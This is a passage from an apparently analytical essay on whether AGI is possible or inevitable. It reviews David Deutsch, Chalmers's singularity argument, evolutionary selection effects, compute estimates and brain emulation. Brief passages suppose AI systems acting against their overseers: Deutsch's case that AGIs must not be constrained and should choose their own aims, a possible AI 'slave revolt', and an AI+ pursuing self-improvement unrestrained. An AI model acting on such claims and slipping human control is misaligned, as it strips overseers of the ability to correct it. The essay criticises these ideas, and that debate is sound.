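Evolution is an even more awkward case for Deutsch. Natural selection in effect had one criterion, how well genes spread, yet it produced people, some of whom take vows of chastity. A process with a fixed criterion can therefore produce minds that do not share it. Deutsch accepts that evolution is the only known way in which thinking has started, and he considers letting AGIs evolve in a virtual world. He rejects the idea because it would probably cause vast suffering, but he does not claim that it could never work.

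His argument shows that a program unable to question its goal would lack something people have. It doesn't settle whether training with rewards must produce such a program, but experiments can help answer that.

### A single missing idea

Deutsch draws on genetics to suggest that people may need only one more idea to build an AGI. In his 2012 Oxford Martin School essay, he reasons that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for this ability must lie in the "relatively tiny number of differences" between human and chimpanzee DNA.

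Geneticists have counted about 35 million single-letter differences between the two genomes, out of some three billion letters. Each difference takes two bits to record the letter and 32 bits for its position, so the whole list would fit in about 150 megabytes. Longer stretches of DNA that only one of the species has would add to this, but better compression would shrink it.

The relevant part may be smaller still. Deutsch told Sana that Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* must already have had the ability, because they made things that seem impossible to make without explanatory knowledge. If so, the important changes happened in the human lineage before *Homo erectus* appeared roughly two million years ago. Only about a third of the differences arose there and then, and most of those probably have no effect on the brain.

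So the list of changes is short by the standards of modern software, but the changes depend on the DNA that humans share with chimpanzees, which already builds eyes, memory and a brain that learns from experience. Similarly, a programmer can sometimes fix a broken program by changing a single character, but that change is useless without the rest of the code. An engineer who starts with an empty computer has to supply everything the shared DNA provides, or find out which parts are unnecessary.

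The genetic evidence also fits a very different theory, that brain size made the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a few mutations that let brain cells keep dividing longer could account for much of that. If this theory is right, the missing idea for AGI would be to make existing systems larger, which is roughly what companies that build ever larger models believe.

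Deutsch rejects this explanation. In *David Deutsch*, a January 2022 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that someone could in principle rewire an ape's brain to run a human mind, since people never use most of their memory at once. He called this a guess, and nobody has tested it. The DNA argument makes it reasonable to think that what people have yet to discover is compact. But it gives little reason to think that it is one idea, and it doesn't indicate how long finding it will take.

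### The case against superintelligence

Many writers, including the philosopher David Chalmers, expect human-level AI to lead on to superintelligence. Deutsch replies with an argument from the universality of computation:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. Any universal computer can emulate the computations of any other.
3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. So humans can think whatever an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
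5. Technology can give humans as much speed and memory as an AGI has.
6. So no AGI could be to humans as humans are to insects.

He defends the third step by pointing out that a person can carry out a Turing machine's operations by mental arithmetic, using pencil and paper when memory runs out. He also discussed with Patel the possibility that some thoughts need a special part of the brain. He said that if somebody were born without the part responsible for love, a device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would do the same job.

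The argument's fourth step is its weakest, because it equates carrying out a computation with understanding. The man in Searle's Chinese room follows his program perfectly but understands no Chinese. Someone who worked through an AGI's program by hand might likewise write down a brilliant theory without knowing what it meant. Deutsch's own view of apes raises the same problem. If an ape's brain could run a human mind, its hardware is good enough for quantum mechanics, yet apes don't understand quantum mechanics. The difference between apes and people must then be the program, so showing that people have universal hardware cannot rule out a program as far above the human one as the human one is above an ape's.

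Deutsch therefore also has to claim that people already run the best kind of program there is, the universal explainer. The astrophysicist Martin Rees doubts this, and suspects that some extraterrestrials understand things as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that anyone who says a thing is beyond understanding must explain why. Without an explanation, he argues, the claim is no better than suggesting that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier. He concedes that his own view, that people can solve every interesting problem, is a philosophical theory that "could not be proved wrong by experiment".

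This is a sensible rule for researchers, who would achieve little if they gave up whenever a problem looked too deep. Some evidence also suggests that people can extend their understanding very far. The proof that classifies all finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra, runs to more than ten thousand pages, and mathematicians understand it by dividing it up and writing it down. But past success does not show that human understanding has no limit, and Deutsch does not prove that it has none.

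### Speed, memory and copies

Even if Deutsch is right that people are capable of any thought, machines might still far exceed the best humans in almost all intellectual work, which is all that superintelligence requires. A program that thought exactly as a good physicist does, but a thousand times faster, would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. Its colleagues could understand each of its papers, but they could not read them as fast as it produced them.

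Hellermark put a version of this to Deutsch, who agreed that faster hardware would mean faster progress in some fields. A mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will think ten times as much, but an astronomer who needs three years of satellite data will still have to wait three years. Deutsch told Pinker that a machine rapidly improving itself is among the least plausible parts of the doom scenario, because better hardware requires experiments, which take time. This is true of chip factories but less true of better programs, because a machine can test those on the computers it already has.

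Deutsch's main answer is that people can use the fast hardware too. He works faster with a computer, and in his view an AGI would be someone with a better one. Patel rightly disputed the assumption that a human brain's speed and memory can easily be expanded. A person with a fast computer still has to read what is on the screen. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and surgeons cannot replace them with quicker ones, whereas an AGI or its owner could add processors on the first day. In 2019 Deutsch suggested that people might be able to run as software even before anyone builds an AGI, which would let them speed up in the same way, but there is no sign of this happening soon.

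When Hellermark asked whether a billion intelligences of Deutsch's calibre would help humanity, Deutsch doubted that they would be much better than one. He cited the economic law of comparative advantage, which he takes to mean that people are valuable because they differ. A billion identical minds, he argued, would want the same job and have the same ideas.

But Deutsch wrote in 2012 that running copies of an AGI would become different through random choices and different experiences. A thousand copies of one chemist, each given a different problem, would soon know different things. Even identical workers gain by dividing up a task, and a hospital would want a second copy of its best surgeon.

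So Deutsch's argument rules out, at most, a permanent difference in kind between machines and people. A large difference in output could still last for as long as engineers find it easier to upgrade machines than brains, and that difference may be the one that matters in a war or a market.

### Why people differ so much

Anyone who holds that all people are universal explainers has to explain why people differ so much in what they manage to understand. Patel cited a national survey in which 21 to 24% of American adults reached only the lowest level of literacy and could not, for example, find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these adults could really explain quantum computing.

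Deutsch answered that they could in principle. He said brain damage can limit a person's hardware but cannot explain a quarter of the population. He attributes the rest to software, meaning ideas, habits and wants. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wished to speak.

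Patel replied with studies of identical twins who grew up in different families. He put the correlation between their IQ scores at 0.8, about as high as between two tests of the same person. Deutsch suggested that some trait, perhaps an aspect of appearance, leads parents to treat such twins alike without noticing. This is possible, but no researcher has found such a trait, and unrelated parents would have to respond to it in the same way. Patel's simpler explanation is that genes affect how well brains work. Deutsch's stronger argument was that an inherited difference need not be permanent, since genes may also supply ideas and inclinations that a person can later change.

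The argument about superintelligence hardly depends on which of them is right about the cause. Both agree that millions of people never learn things that others find easy. If differences in software alone can cause this among humans, they could also put a machine with better software and faster learning ahead of every human, whatever people might have achieved in principle.

### Language models

In 2012 Deutsch wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in sixty years, and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. A reader quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that Bayesian networks and some kinds of neural network were important advances. Neural networks later became the basis of language models, so the reader was right if language models are a step towards AGI.

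Deutsch thinks large language models lead almost the opposite way from AGI. He told Sana in September 2025 that they let him write perhaps twice as fast and that he hopes they will go much further. But he thinks they apply knowledge that people have already created, much as someone does when adding 357 to 753. He considers this mindless because the objective is fixed in advance, whereas a gardener works out what the garden should be while working on it. When Pinker praised a language model's poem about electrons that Deutsch had reproduced on his website, Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. The comparison is unfair, because the poem had to make sense, fit its subject and sound right all at once.

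Some of what Deutsch wrote in 2019 has not held up well. He said that all the effort that had ever made AIs more capable had gone into narrowing their range of potential "thoughts". This describes chess programs well, but language models improved as developers trained them on a wider range of text, and they now write software, translate and argue about philosophy. He also said that nobody would reach generality by adding one predetermined ability after another. He may be right, but developers did not add language models' abilities one at a time.

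GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's games are even harder for Deutsch to dismiss, because working out their unexplained rules by experiment looks like conjecture and criticism on a small scale. He could fairly answer that the designers had decided what would count as winning, and that Astra had not chosen to play.

### The quantum gravity test

Altman was in Berlin on 24 September 2025 to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. Its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and surprised him by bringing in its author, David Deutsch, on a live link from Oxford. TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* describes the scene.

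Altman proposed a test for AGI based on quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity and that physicists have sought for decades. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* quotes him imagining that a future model, GPT-8, worked out such a theory and could tell its story. The model would have to explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

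For Deutsch, having a story matters more to general intelligence than physics does. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that people show their general intelligence through their stories, because human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". A machine that answers a prompt has not chosen a motivation, however good its answer is.

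Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, set a similar standard in January 2026. He said that an AGI would have to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and that today's systems were "nowhere near", however many Erdős problems they solved. AI systems had by then begun to solve some of these problems, which were left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the remarks with approval and notes that a few months later Hassabis was predicting AGI for about 2030.

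Solutions to such problems are fairly easy to verify. Mathematicians can read a published proof line by line, or have a computer check it once someone has translated it into a formal language. They also have to search old journals in case someone has already solved the problem. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports a grander claim that Brockman made in 2026. He said that a physicist gave an OpenAI model a problem the physicist had been working on for some time, and the model solved it within twelve hours. The physicist reportedly said that humanity might never have solved it. Brockman's account names neither the physicist nor the problem, so it remains a company's claim about its own product.

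These results address only half of the test, by suggesting that a machine can find solutions people had failed to find. Erdős chose the first set of problems and the physicist chose his own, so neither case shows a machine deciding what was worth solving. Proving a conjecture also differs from replacing a theory of physics, because with a conjecture it is clear from the start what success would look like.

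Still, Deutsch should not treat these results as merely advanced arithmetic. Andrew Wiles spent seven years trying to prove Fermat's last theorem, a goal set in the seventeenth century, and he had to invent ideas and discard the ones that failed. If a program finds a proof of comparable originality, then much conjecture and criticism is possible without the freedom to choose the goal.

### What would refute him

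When Hellermark asked what would be a sign of AGI, Deutsch said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not anything in the machine. The theory would explain why everyone had been wrong about general intelligence, and any program with the property it described would be an AGI. Taken strictly, this means that no performance could count as evidence of AGI, yet in the same month Deutsch accepted Altman's test, which is a test of performance. The most charitable reading is that he expects the theory to come first but would accept an extraordinary enough achievement without it.

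The test is also flawed, because language models have learned from many scientists' memoirs and could write a moving account of a discovery they had made in a quite different way. Examiners would need the full record of the work, including the failed attempts and any instructions people gave the model.

The demand for a theory is also too strict, because evolution produced human minds without one. Engineers might likewise build an AGI by trial and error without understanding it. The lack of a theory is therefore poor evidence that no AGI exists or is close.

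Some of Deutsch's claims can still be tested. If a model trained with rewards passed Altman's test, it would refute Deutsch's view that such training leads away from AGI. His rejection of superintelligence is much harder to refute. The obvious counterexample would be a machine's theory that made correct predictions but that no person could understand. Deutsch could always reply that people needed more time, more memory or better teaching.

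### AGIs as people

Deutsch would give AGIs full human rights and the same membership in the culture as humans. He and Siskin write in their summary of his Cambridge talk that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery. He told Sana that the first thing an AGI would own is the computer it runs on. An employer would have to pay it. If it wanted to copy itself onto someone else's computer, the owner would have to agree and give up the machine for good, as a donor gives up a kidney. Its makers would have to educate it as parents educate a child, and let it choose its own aims.

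The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that nobody could punish a robot, since it could restore itself from a copy. Deutsch replies that copies need hardware, which costs money, and that courts could fine an AGI as they fine people. He compares making a backup to escape punishment to a gang boss sending subordinates to commit his crimes, which the law already deals with. He also argues that most people keep their promises for better reasons than fear of punishment.

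He thinks this policy is also the safest. He told Pinker that the most likely AI catastrophe is a slave revolt, and that societies are already very good at raising people who do not threaten them. He estimated that at most about one child in a hundred million grows up to be a serious danger. Since nobody knows how an AGI will work, he compared AGI safety research to research on starship safety. These arguments have persuaded some people who used to fear AI. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes how Deutsch's work changed the mind of its writer, who had regarded AI as humanity's greatest threat for about a decade.

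Pinker was not persuaded, because he thinks a system's goals are independent of its intelligence. On his view, engineers could build a highly intelligent machine with the goal of serving people, and he would prefer that they build tools rather than rivals. Deutsch answered that a creative being cannot be obedient, which again depends on his claim that thinkers must be free to revise their goals. If that claim is wrong, his policy could be dangerous, because it would give property and legal protection to a machine with a fixed and harmful goal.

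His comparison with children also assumes that AGIs would go wrong independently of one another, as children with separate upbringings do. But a hundred million copies of one badly raised AGI would all start with the same faults. In 2012 Deutsch imagined that a rogue programmer might create billions of AGIs, and asked whether they should all have the vote, but did not answer. The property rules he described to Sana would discourage an AGI from copying itself, but they would not stop a programmer who already owned the computers from making copies.

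## The argument from the existence of human intelligence

Deutsch's argument from the universality of computation shows that a program for general intelligence exists, but not that anyone can find it. Human beings are some evidence that it can be found, because natural selection produced their general intelligence without foresight. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) makes one argument from this fact and another from the prospect of copying a brain. He concludes that people will create human-level AI, and that superintelligence will follow.

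He says this conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. If AGI is avoidable, defeaters are much of the reason.

### Two arguments for human-level AI

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. His evolution argument is the shorter of the two:

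1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or forethought. Engineers have both, so they should be much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument in the 1970s, comparing intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did.

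Flight is a favourable example, though. Evolution also produced living cells, and nobody has yet built one from simple chemicals. Aircraft designers succeeded because a fixed wing and a propeller are simpler than a bird, and nobody knows whether something simpler than a human brain could think. Chalmers concedes that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history, or enormous luck, to produce intelligence.

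His emulation argument has an extra premise:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a system of parts that interact according to laws, such as a heart. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce its behavior. He gives two reasons to think people will be able to do this. The first is that a computer can simulate any physical process as closely as one likes. This has the same weakness as Deutsch's argument, because it ignores how much computing power this would take. The second is that biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating organs, with no limit in sight. The work on real brains since 2010 provides a test of this claim about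 progress.

Chalmers answers most of the familiar objections by setting few requirements for AI. He answers Penrose by allowing it to be something other than an ordinary computer, and Searle by requiring only that it behave intelligently. He takes most seriously the objection that something non-physical helps control the brain, but he sees little evidence that this happens.

His own forecast was cautious, putting the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half. He said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years, but Brockman announced "the AGI era" sixteen years later.

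### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers adds a stage between human-level AI and superintelligence. He calls it AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He calls superintelligence AI++ and defines it as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He expects each stage to follow the previous one within decades, again absent defeaters.

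The step to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers who train a machine can give it a better learning algorithm or more training. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because it produces human-level intelligence but practice at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a perfect copy of an average brain is only as intelligent as an average person. Chalmers replies that emulated brains on fast computers could help to find an extendible method. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the premises about emulation.

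The step to AI++ comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this argument the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

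Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type. He answers that small differences in ability can have large effects, citing Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. One example is weak evidence for a law that must hold over dozens of generations of AI systems. Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so a cleverer designer may face harder problems.

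A critic could also deny that there is much room above human intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit. But Deutsch treats the ability to explain as all or nothing, so any species that has it is already at the limit, and humans reaching it would be no coincidence. Chalmers's reasoning is stronger against people who think of intelligence as a scale, as most people who predict superintelligence do.

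### What "absent defeaters" leaves out

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war, a nanotechnology accident or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are disinclination, when people do not want to build AI, and active prevention, when some people use legal, financial or military means to stop others. Any of these could arise before or after human-level AI. Even AI+ systems might decline to create successors, because people had designed them that way or they saw that successors would not serve their interests.

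He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it "far from obvious" that there will be any. He doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the subject at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. The record of bans on other technologies is better evidence than one group's guess about one government.

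The two arguments for human-level AI therefore support the first two of the five conditions for inevitability, that AGI is physically possible and that there is an affordable way to build it. Disinclination would break the third condition, that someone tries, and active prevention would break the fourth, that nobody stops them for good. Chalmers says that considerations internal to AI cannot rule out such defeaters, so someone who accepts all his premises can still consistently believe that nobody will ever build AGI.

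His conclusion still has content, because he does not count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater. If intelligence had an upper limit just above the human level, for instance, that limit would not be a defeater, and he would be wrong.

However, his wording does hide some of the role of choice. The emulation argument's second premise is that people "will have" the capacity to emulate a brain, with no mention of defeaters. But to acquire that capacity, thousands of people have to work on microscopes, brain maps and software for decades, and others have to pay them. A lack of interest could stop people from acquiring the capacity, as well as from using it once they have it.

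Chalmers thinks superintelligence might be inevitable in one case. If people first built an AI+ that greatly valued creating even better systems, no equally capable machine would be there to restrain it.

### Would anyone notice if intelligence were rare?

The evolution argument also has a problem that Chalmers does not discuss. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) ask what human evolution reveals about how hard it is to produce intelligence. They begin with two extreme possibilities. In one, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, brains improve smoothly, and intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, workable algorithms are so rare that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets.

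Whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, every intelligent species that studies its own past will find that evolution produced it, because planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence have no one to observe the failure. Lottery winners who had never met a loser would have a similar problem if they estimated the odds from their own success. So the fact that human beings evolved does not, on its own, show that evolving them was easy. If it took extraordinary luck, engineers could spend a very long time looking for what evolution found by chance.

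Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence is uninformative here. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this but unable to see its number, and are asked how likely it is that the coin landed tails.

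According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone in your position wakes up in a room either way. Then you learn that your number is 10 or lower. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had a 10 in 1,000 chance if it landed tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails.

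Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before you see your number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Once you learn that your number is 10 or lower, heads and tails become equally likely, since ten people occupy those rooms whichever way the coin fell.

| Rule | Before you see the room number | After you see a number from 1 to 10 | What the existence of humans implies about evolution |
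|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely | Nothing about whether intelligence evolves easily |
| Self-Indication Assumption | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely | Intelligence almost certainly does not need extreme luck |

Someone who starts out evenly divided between easy and hard evolution stays evenly divided under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if the group is all evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, easy evolution becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, because it leads to that many times as many observers. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone using this assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was easy.

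That is a lot to conclude about biology from the fact that we exist. The rule has other odd consequences. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. A government would be unwise to base its plans for AGI on such a rule. The Self-Sampling Assumption has a practical advantage because its conclusions depend on what biologists find. Under that assumption, the evolution argument needs further evidence, some of which is available.

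### Crows, octopuses and locks

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, luck can hide how hard an evolutionary step was only if that step led to human beings. People would exist whether or not other lineages had evolved their abilities. If an ability appears in several separate lineages, it was probably not very hard to evolve from where those lineages began.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely simple nervous system. Yet octopuses have large brains for their size, good memories and some skill with tools. The human line split from the crow line about 300 million years ago and from the elephant line about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, untrained in the task, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution has thus produced complex learning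 and tool use several times from very simple beginnings.

This rules out some ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve, but not all. Slides by Shulman, published by the AI safety research institute MIRI, set out three ways to read the evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once animals have nervous systems. Or the hard part may lie between the intelligence of a crow and that of a person. Or the wormlike ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually good kind of nervous system, which all its descendants inherited. Eyes show how this last case could arise. They evolved separately in many animals, but all use proteins and regulatory genes that a common ancestor already had.

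Engineers have more reason to worry about the gap between crows and people. As far as anyone knows, only the human line has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this may not mean much, since the first species to reach it tends to take over the planet and prevent others from following. They also warn that a crow's brain may work in a way that does not scale up, just as a chess program can beat grandmasters without being a step towards conversation.

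The timing of evolution provides a separate clue, which the economist Robin Hanson explained with an example about locks. People have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only from those who succeed. Some of the locks are easy, while others would take ten hours or a million years on average. Among those who succeed, each hard lock seems to have taken about the same time, roughly a quarter of an hour, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. You can't tell from these times how hard a lock is, but you can tell that an hour doesn't leave room for hundreds of hard locks.

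Earth has existed for about 4.5 billion years and will probably stay habitable for about 1.1 billion more. A step in evolution is hard if it would take longer than that whole period on average. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. So among Earth-like planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it evolves within the first 4.5 billion years is about (4.5 ÷ 5.6)ⁿ. That share is about 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven by Hanson's calculation, and less than one in a billion for a hundred. Human beings appeared about a billion years before the end of the habitable period, so there were probably only a few hard steps.

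The same model implies that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. This fits Deutsch's view that a single idea separates people from apes, but a single remaining step could still be almost any degree of hard, because in this model the time a hard step took doesn't reveal its difficulty. The physicist Brandon Carter, who devised this way of reasoning, concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Otherwise, it would be a strange coincidence that intelligence took about as long to appear on Earth as Earth stays habitable.

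Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolution argument but does not defeat it. That seems right, because programmers can skip most of the steps that may have required extreme luck, such as the origin of life and of complex cells. The evidence against such luck is strongest for the period after nervous systems appeared, which is the part of evolution that AI researchers need to repeat.

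### The cost of replaying evolution

Even if evolution did not need much luck, it did have an immense number of animals to experiment on. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to repeat the process. They count neurons because a programmer who wants to know whether an evolved brain is any good has to run it. The calculation goes as follows:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. With a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons each, they have 10²⁴ neurons between them. Allowing for all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵.
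2. A simple model of one neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP per second. A very detailed model needs about 10¹⁰, and a model that lumps neurons together may need only one.
3. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life.

Their result is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, sustained for a year. The upper figure follows from these numbers, since 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ is 10⁴⁴, but the lower one doesn't, because even one FLOP per second for each neuron gives 10³⁴, a thousand times more than they state.

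The discrepancy hardly matters, because even the lower figure, 10³¹ FLOP per second, is far out of reach. At that speed, a year-long replay of evolution would take about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, roughly 600 billion times as much as the largest known AI training run, which used about 5 × 10²⁶. Companies often keep such figures secret, so there may have been a larger run. Shulman and Bostrom noted in 2012 that computers of a given price were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would have taken Japan's K computer, then one of the fastest in the world, from 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to about 10³¹.

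Engineers could evolve intelligence with much less computation than it would take to replay natural evolution in full. Much of natural selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems, mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring, and selection often favours animals that breed early over animals that think well. A programmer could select for intelligence alone. But Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to estimate the savings, and wrote that they might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten. To bring the replay down to the size of the largest known training run, engineers would need savings of about 12 orders at the bottom of the published range and 25 at the top. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. And if intelligence did take great luck to evolve, the programmer would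 have to simulate many planets.

So this part of the argument shows that anyone who wants an AGI needs a better method than natural evolution, not that people have the resources to evolve one.

### The cost of running a brain

Running a brain that already exists takes much less computation. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which compares several ways of estimating the amount. The one he trusts most starts from the brain's mechanisms. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

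Carlsmith used other methods as checks. He scaled up from programs that already do the work of the retina or the visual cortex, and he set a ceiling using the brain's energy consumption and the physical minimum of energy a computation can use. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, "given the right software", and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He calls the evidence inconclusive, and neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

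At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, thirty years of a person's life come to about 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Computation | Total FLOP | Size relative to the largest known training run |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty years of a brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10²⁴ | One five-hundredth |
| Thirty years of a brain, at 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | One fifth |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Thirty years of a brain, at 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | About 2,000 times |
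| Replay of evolution, low published estimate | 3 × 10³⁸ | About 600 billion times |
| Replay of evolution, high published estimate | 3 × 10⁵¹ | About 6 × 10²⁴ times |

If Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed is roughly right, a company has already used as much computation to train one model as five hundred people use in their first thirty years. By the same estimate, computers are also fast enough. When Carlsmith wrote, a chip that could do 10¹⁴ FLOP per second cost about $10,000, so ten of them, for about $100,000, matched the speed of a brain. They did not have enough memory and could not move data quickly enough, but his estimate leaves out both requirements.

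This undermines an old argument that AGI is impossible in practice because no affordable computer could match a brain. It is much weaker evidence about whether people will find the program. Making a system usually takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition program that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ it needed to classify a picture.

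A person's first thirty years can be compared to a training run, but a baby does not start from nothing. Evolution has already shaped how her brain grows, what catches her attention and how she learns. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore applies to someone who already knows how to build a newborn's brain, or something equally good at learning. Someone who knows nothing and has to search as evolution did would need at least 10³⁸ FLOP. Existing training runs use more than 10²⁴ FLOP but far less than 10³⁸. Whether today's hardware is enough depends on how much of evolution's search researchers can replace with their own ideas, which cannot be determined from estimates of the brain's speed.

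If the largest training runs have not produced AGI, either the brain does more computation than Carlsmith thinks, or it learns much more from each operation than current programs do. The second explanation would fit Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent machine would need far less data.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Whole brain emulation would avoid the search for a method of building intelligence, because engineers would copy the brain that evolution produced without having to understand it. They would need a map of the brain's wiring, measurements of how its neurons behave and a computer model that combines the two. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews progress on all three.

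A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation produces them through the same internal processes. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation of her brain would either remember the event or report that it could not.

Progress has been fastest on wiring maps. Researchers have complete maps, called connectomes, for a millimetre-long worm with about 300 neurons and for adult fruit flies. In 2026 the Janelia Research Campus and Google announced a complete map of a male fly's brain with more than 300 million connections, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. For mammals, researchers have only fragments. The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers one cubic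 millimetre, about a millionth of the whole brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The price of mapping neurons is falling quickly. Each neuron in the original worm map cost about $16,500, while recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 a neuron. At that price, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to correct the computer's tracing errors. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the 2025 review, now puts the mouse brain at about five years and $100 million, thanks to better microscopy and software that does most of the checking. At that rate, less than $1.50 a neuron, a human brain would cost about $120 billion. A rich country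 could afford that, though human neurons are larger and would probably cost more.

Measuring what neurons do is much harder than mapping how they connect. Researchers make wiring maps from dead brains, which they slice thinly or expand with a polymer. These maps reveal little about how strongly each connection acts or when a neuron will fire, so researchers also need recordings from living animals. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best results cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's nervous system, and most of these recordings are too slow to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings of this kind in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and then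 apply those rules to larger brains, but nobody yet knows whether this will work.

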